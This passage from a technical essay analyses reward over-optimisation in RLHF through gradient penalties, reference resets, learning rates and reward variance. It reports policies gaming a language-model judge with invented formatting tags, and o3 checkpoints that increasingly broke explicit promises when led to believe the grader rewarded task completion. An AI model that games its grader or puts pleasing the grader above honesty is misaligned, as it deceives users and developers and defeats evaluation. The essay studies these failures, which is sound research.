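Sharp pairs prove that the reward model is wrong, but a reward model without them can also be wrong. In the length example from the previous section, the frozen reward model is a straight line with a slope of 2, so it has no sharp peaks. If average length is the policy's only parameter, the gradient is 2 everywhere and the penalty is the same for every policy, so the policy over-optimises exactly as before.

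The second step is also weaker than it looks. With a single prompt, the expected proxy reward has zero slope at an exact maximum whether the peak is broad or narrow, so in that case the argument relies mainly on the smoothness assumption. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that language models violate the assumption of normal noise, and that distance between two pieces of text is hard to define. The case for their method therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

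### Experiments with the gradient penalty

The method estimates the penalty's effect by finite differences, an approach that *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) studied in supervised learning. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce ‖∇J‖². In one set-up this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

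Ackermann and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models in three settings. For general instructions (the AlpacaFarm dataset), they trained a reward model on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the final answers. For school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the reward came either from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and returned a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage win rate against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the percentage accuracy for GSM8K.

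| Source of reward | Parameters | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
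| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The differences were largest with the language-model judge. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to add brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge, and the larger one ended far below its starting accuracy. With fixed rules there was less to exploit, but the unpenalised policy still concentrated on the easy formatting reward. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a harder problem set, fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between updates 250 and 1,000. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

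The AlpacaFarm results bear more directly on over-optimising a learned reward. All those runs used early stopping, so the gradient penalty improved the best checkpoint as well as delaying a collapse. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all three repetitions, by between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. They tuned both penalties in that comparison but neither in the GSM8K experiments, where a better-tuned KL penalty might have narrowed the gaps.

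One result fits the theory poorly. In principle, the program should generate new answers after moving the parameters and before computing the second gradient. But in single runs on a summarisation task, the best win rate was 53.0% with new answers and 58.4% with reused ones. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the extra sampling noise. The benefit may depend as much on such implementation details as on the quantity penalised in the theory.

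They also found that the gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. The three-answer example shows why this can happen and why a rising norm is an unreliable warning. The table gives the squared gradient norm under the exact update for a policy with one parameter per answer.

| Total step size | Mean gold reward | ‖∇J‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.041 |
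| 3 | −0.02 | 0.089 |
| 4 | −0.74 | 0.117 |
| 8 | −1.96 | 0.0003 |

The norm falls while the policy settles on B and rises as C takes over. But the gold reward peaks at a total step size of 1.27, well before the norm starts to rise. Once C has taken over completely, the norm is almost zero and the policy is nearly as bad as it can be. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if the proxy has a flat but wrong maximum, a small gradient would be misleading and the penalty could even cause the policy to exploit that maximum. They did not see this in their experiments.

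### Reference resets

If updates are exact, resetting the reference policy to the current one only weakens the KL penalty, so k rounds with a penalty of τ end at the same policy as one round with a penalty of τ/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this relation and report that real training departs from it.

They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table gives the share of the trained models' summaries that the reward model preferred to the reference summaries.

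| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, they compared a penalty of 0.3 with resets every 200 updates against a fixed penalty of 0.06. After about five resets, the proxy rewards were similar, as the exact update predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed penalty matched that gold reward. Gradually weakening the penalty while keeping the original reference narrowed the gap but did not close it.

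Ackermann and colleagues explain the advantage as implicit gradient regularisation. The gradient norm jumped after each reset, then fell once the proxy reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell too, so each new round started from a policy whose answers the reward model scored more accurately. These measurements support a link between gradient norm and reward-model accuracy, but they do not establish that finite steps cause the gradient norm to fall. A strong KL penalty within each round may also discourage changes that earn no reward, which would help for a different reason.

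### Would a smaller learning rate make things worse?

These results suggest that if finite steps act as a gradient penalty proportional to the learning rate, and a gradient penalty reduces over-optimisation, then a smaller learning rate should weaken the penalty and allow more over-optimisation. The boosting analogy implies the opposite. Neither Barrett and Dherin nor Ackermann and colleagues tested this inference, and two features of real training complicate it.

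The first is the optimiser. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.000003, the hidden penalty would be hundreds of times weaker than the weakest explicit penalty in the AlpacaFarm experiments. But Ackermann and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derived the corresponding hidden term. Through most of training it is approximately

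(h/2) × [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] × (sum of the absolute slopes),

where β₁ and β₂ set how long Adam remembers past gradients and squared gradients. At the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The term is negative, so finite steps work against reducing the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues used exactly these values. A smaller learning rate would then weaken a harmful effect, which is the direction that the boosting analogy suggests. It also means that Barrett and Dherin's theorem cannot simply explain the success of reference resets.

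Cattaneo and colleagues assume that every step uses all the data. In their experiments on image classifiers, a stronger predicted effect went with worse accuracy on new images. The sign can turn positive again late in training, when gradients become very small. *Watch Your Step* (2026) adds that the solution Adam tends to reach in classification depends on how the learning rate changes during training, so comparing one high rate with one low rate might not settle the question.

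Sampling noise is the second complication. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to training on small random batches, where the hidden penalty applies to the average squared gradient of the batches. That average equals the squared gradient on all the data plus the variance between batches, which shrinks as batches grow. For small batches, the strength of the penalty therefore depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling both leaves it roughly unchanged. The proof covers repeated passes through a fixed dataset in random order, but in RLHF each batch contains new answers from a changing policy, so the result may not carry over.

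The available experiments do not isolate the effect, so its sign in RLHF is still unknown. Ackermann and colleagues tried three learning rates and chose 0.000005 with the gradient penalty and 0.000003 without it, so they chose the lowest rate, 0.000001, in neither case. At that rate the policy may have moved too little in the time allowed. A lower rate did better in runs by Çağatan and Akgün, though smaller total movement could account for that. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compared learning rates and found the software's default of 0.000014 to be a good choice, but measured only the reward that training optimises. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a higher rate made PPO learn faster and less steadily, and its answers lost variety sooner. A direct test would train with several learning rates, under both Adam and plain gradient descent, and compare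 gold rewards at the same KL divergence.

### Flatness that only slows training

A small gradient can also mean that the policy has barely begun to learn. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's answers. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the gradient is small, even if the model ranks those answers perfectly.

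Under the exact update, the mean gold reward changes at a rate of Cov(g, r), the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 for the gold reward and 0.1 for the proxy reward, the mean gold reward can rise by at most 0.1 per unit of total step size.

Razin and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary gradients and language models that write token by token. The time needed to raise any reward by a given amount, proxy or gold, is at least proportional to

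(variance of the proxy reward)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Training can be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a much less accurate one, and a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the gold reward.

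Low reward variance produces a different kind of flatness from the one Ackermann and colleagues want. In theirs, the policy already earns a high proxy reward and would keep it if its parameters changed slightly. On a plateau caused by low reward variance, the policy may be earning very little. The gradient is small in both cases, so the gradient norm alone cannot distinguish them, and a strong enough gradient penalty could keep a policy on a low-reward plateau.

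Slow training does not protect the gold reward either. If every proxy reward in the three-answer example were a tenth as large, the exact update would need ten times the total step size to reach each policy, but the gold reward would peak at the same policy as before. A larger step size would restore the original speed. Razin and colleagues analyse the limit of very small learning rates because RLHF uses small ones, so their theory leaves out any hidden penalty from finite steps.

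### Policies that learn to please the grader

Two policies can give the same answers throughout training for different reasons. One might do what its developers intend, while the other does whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

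| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training. Behaviour changed relatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader.

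The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how such a tendency spreads. In its model, a behaviour's log-weight grows with each batch by the product of a learning constant, the share of answers that show the behaviour, and the behaviour's average advantage in reward. Suppose one behaviour appears in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.2, and another in 1% with an advantage of 1. The first initially gains weight twice as fast. Halving the learning constant halves both gains, so in this model step size changes the speed of selection but not its direction. A trait must appear in some answers to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds in small language models that a trait spreads if it is correlated with reward, even when the reward does not depend on it.

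Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out rare. Højmark and colleagues give a similar reason to expect more reward-seeking, which is that tracking the grader's preferences works in many different environments.

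Under the exact update, smaller steps would not prevent this. We can treat each strategy as a single action whose reward is its average over all tasks. If pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend get the same average reward, every update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the grader makes mistakes, pleasing it gets a higher average. For example, if it gets one extra point on 2% of tasks, then after a total step size of 100, its odds relative to the intended strategy have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, whether training took 100 steps or 10,000.

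Early stopping could help, since the early o3 checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader. But it would lose any useful abilities that later training added, and ordinary evaluations might not show when to stop, because a policy that pleases graders can do well on those too. Fresh labels also can't distinguish the two strategies wherever both give the same answers.

The size of steps in the network's parameters could still influence which of two equally rewarded strategies training finds. Nobody has shown that the intended strategy lies in the flatter region. A single strategy of pleasing the grader might even be more robust than the intended one, and a preference for flat solutions would then favour it.
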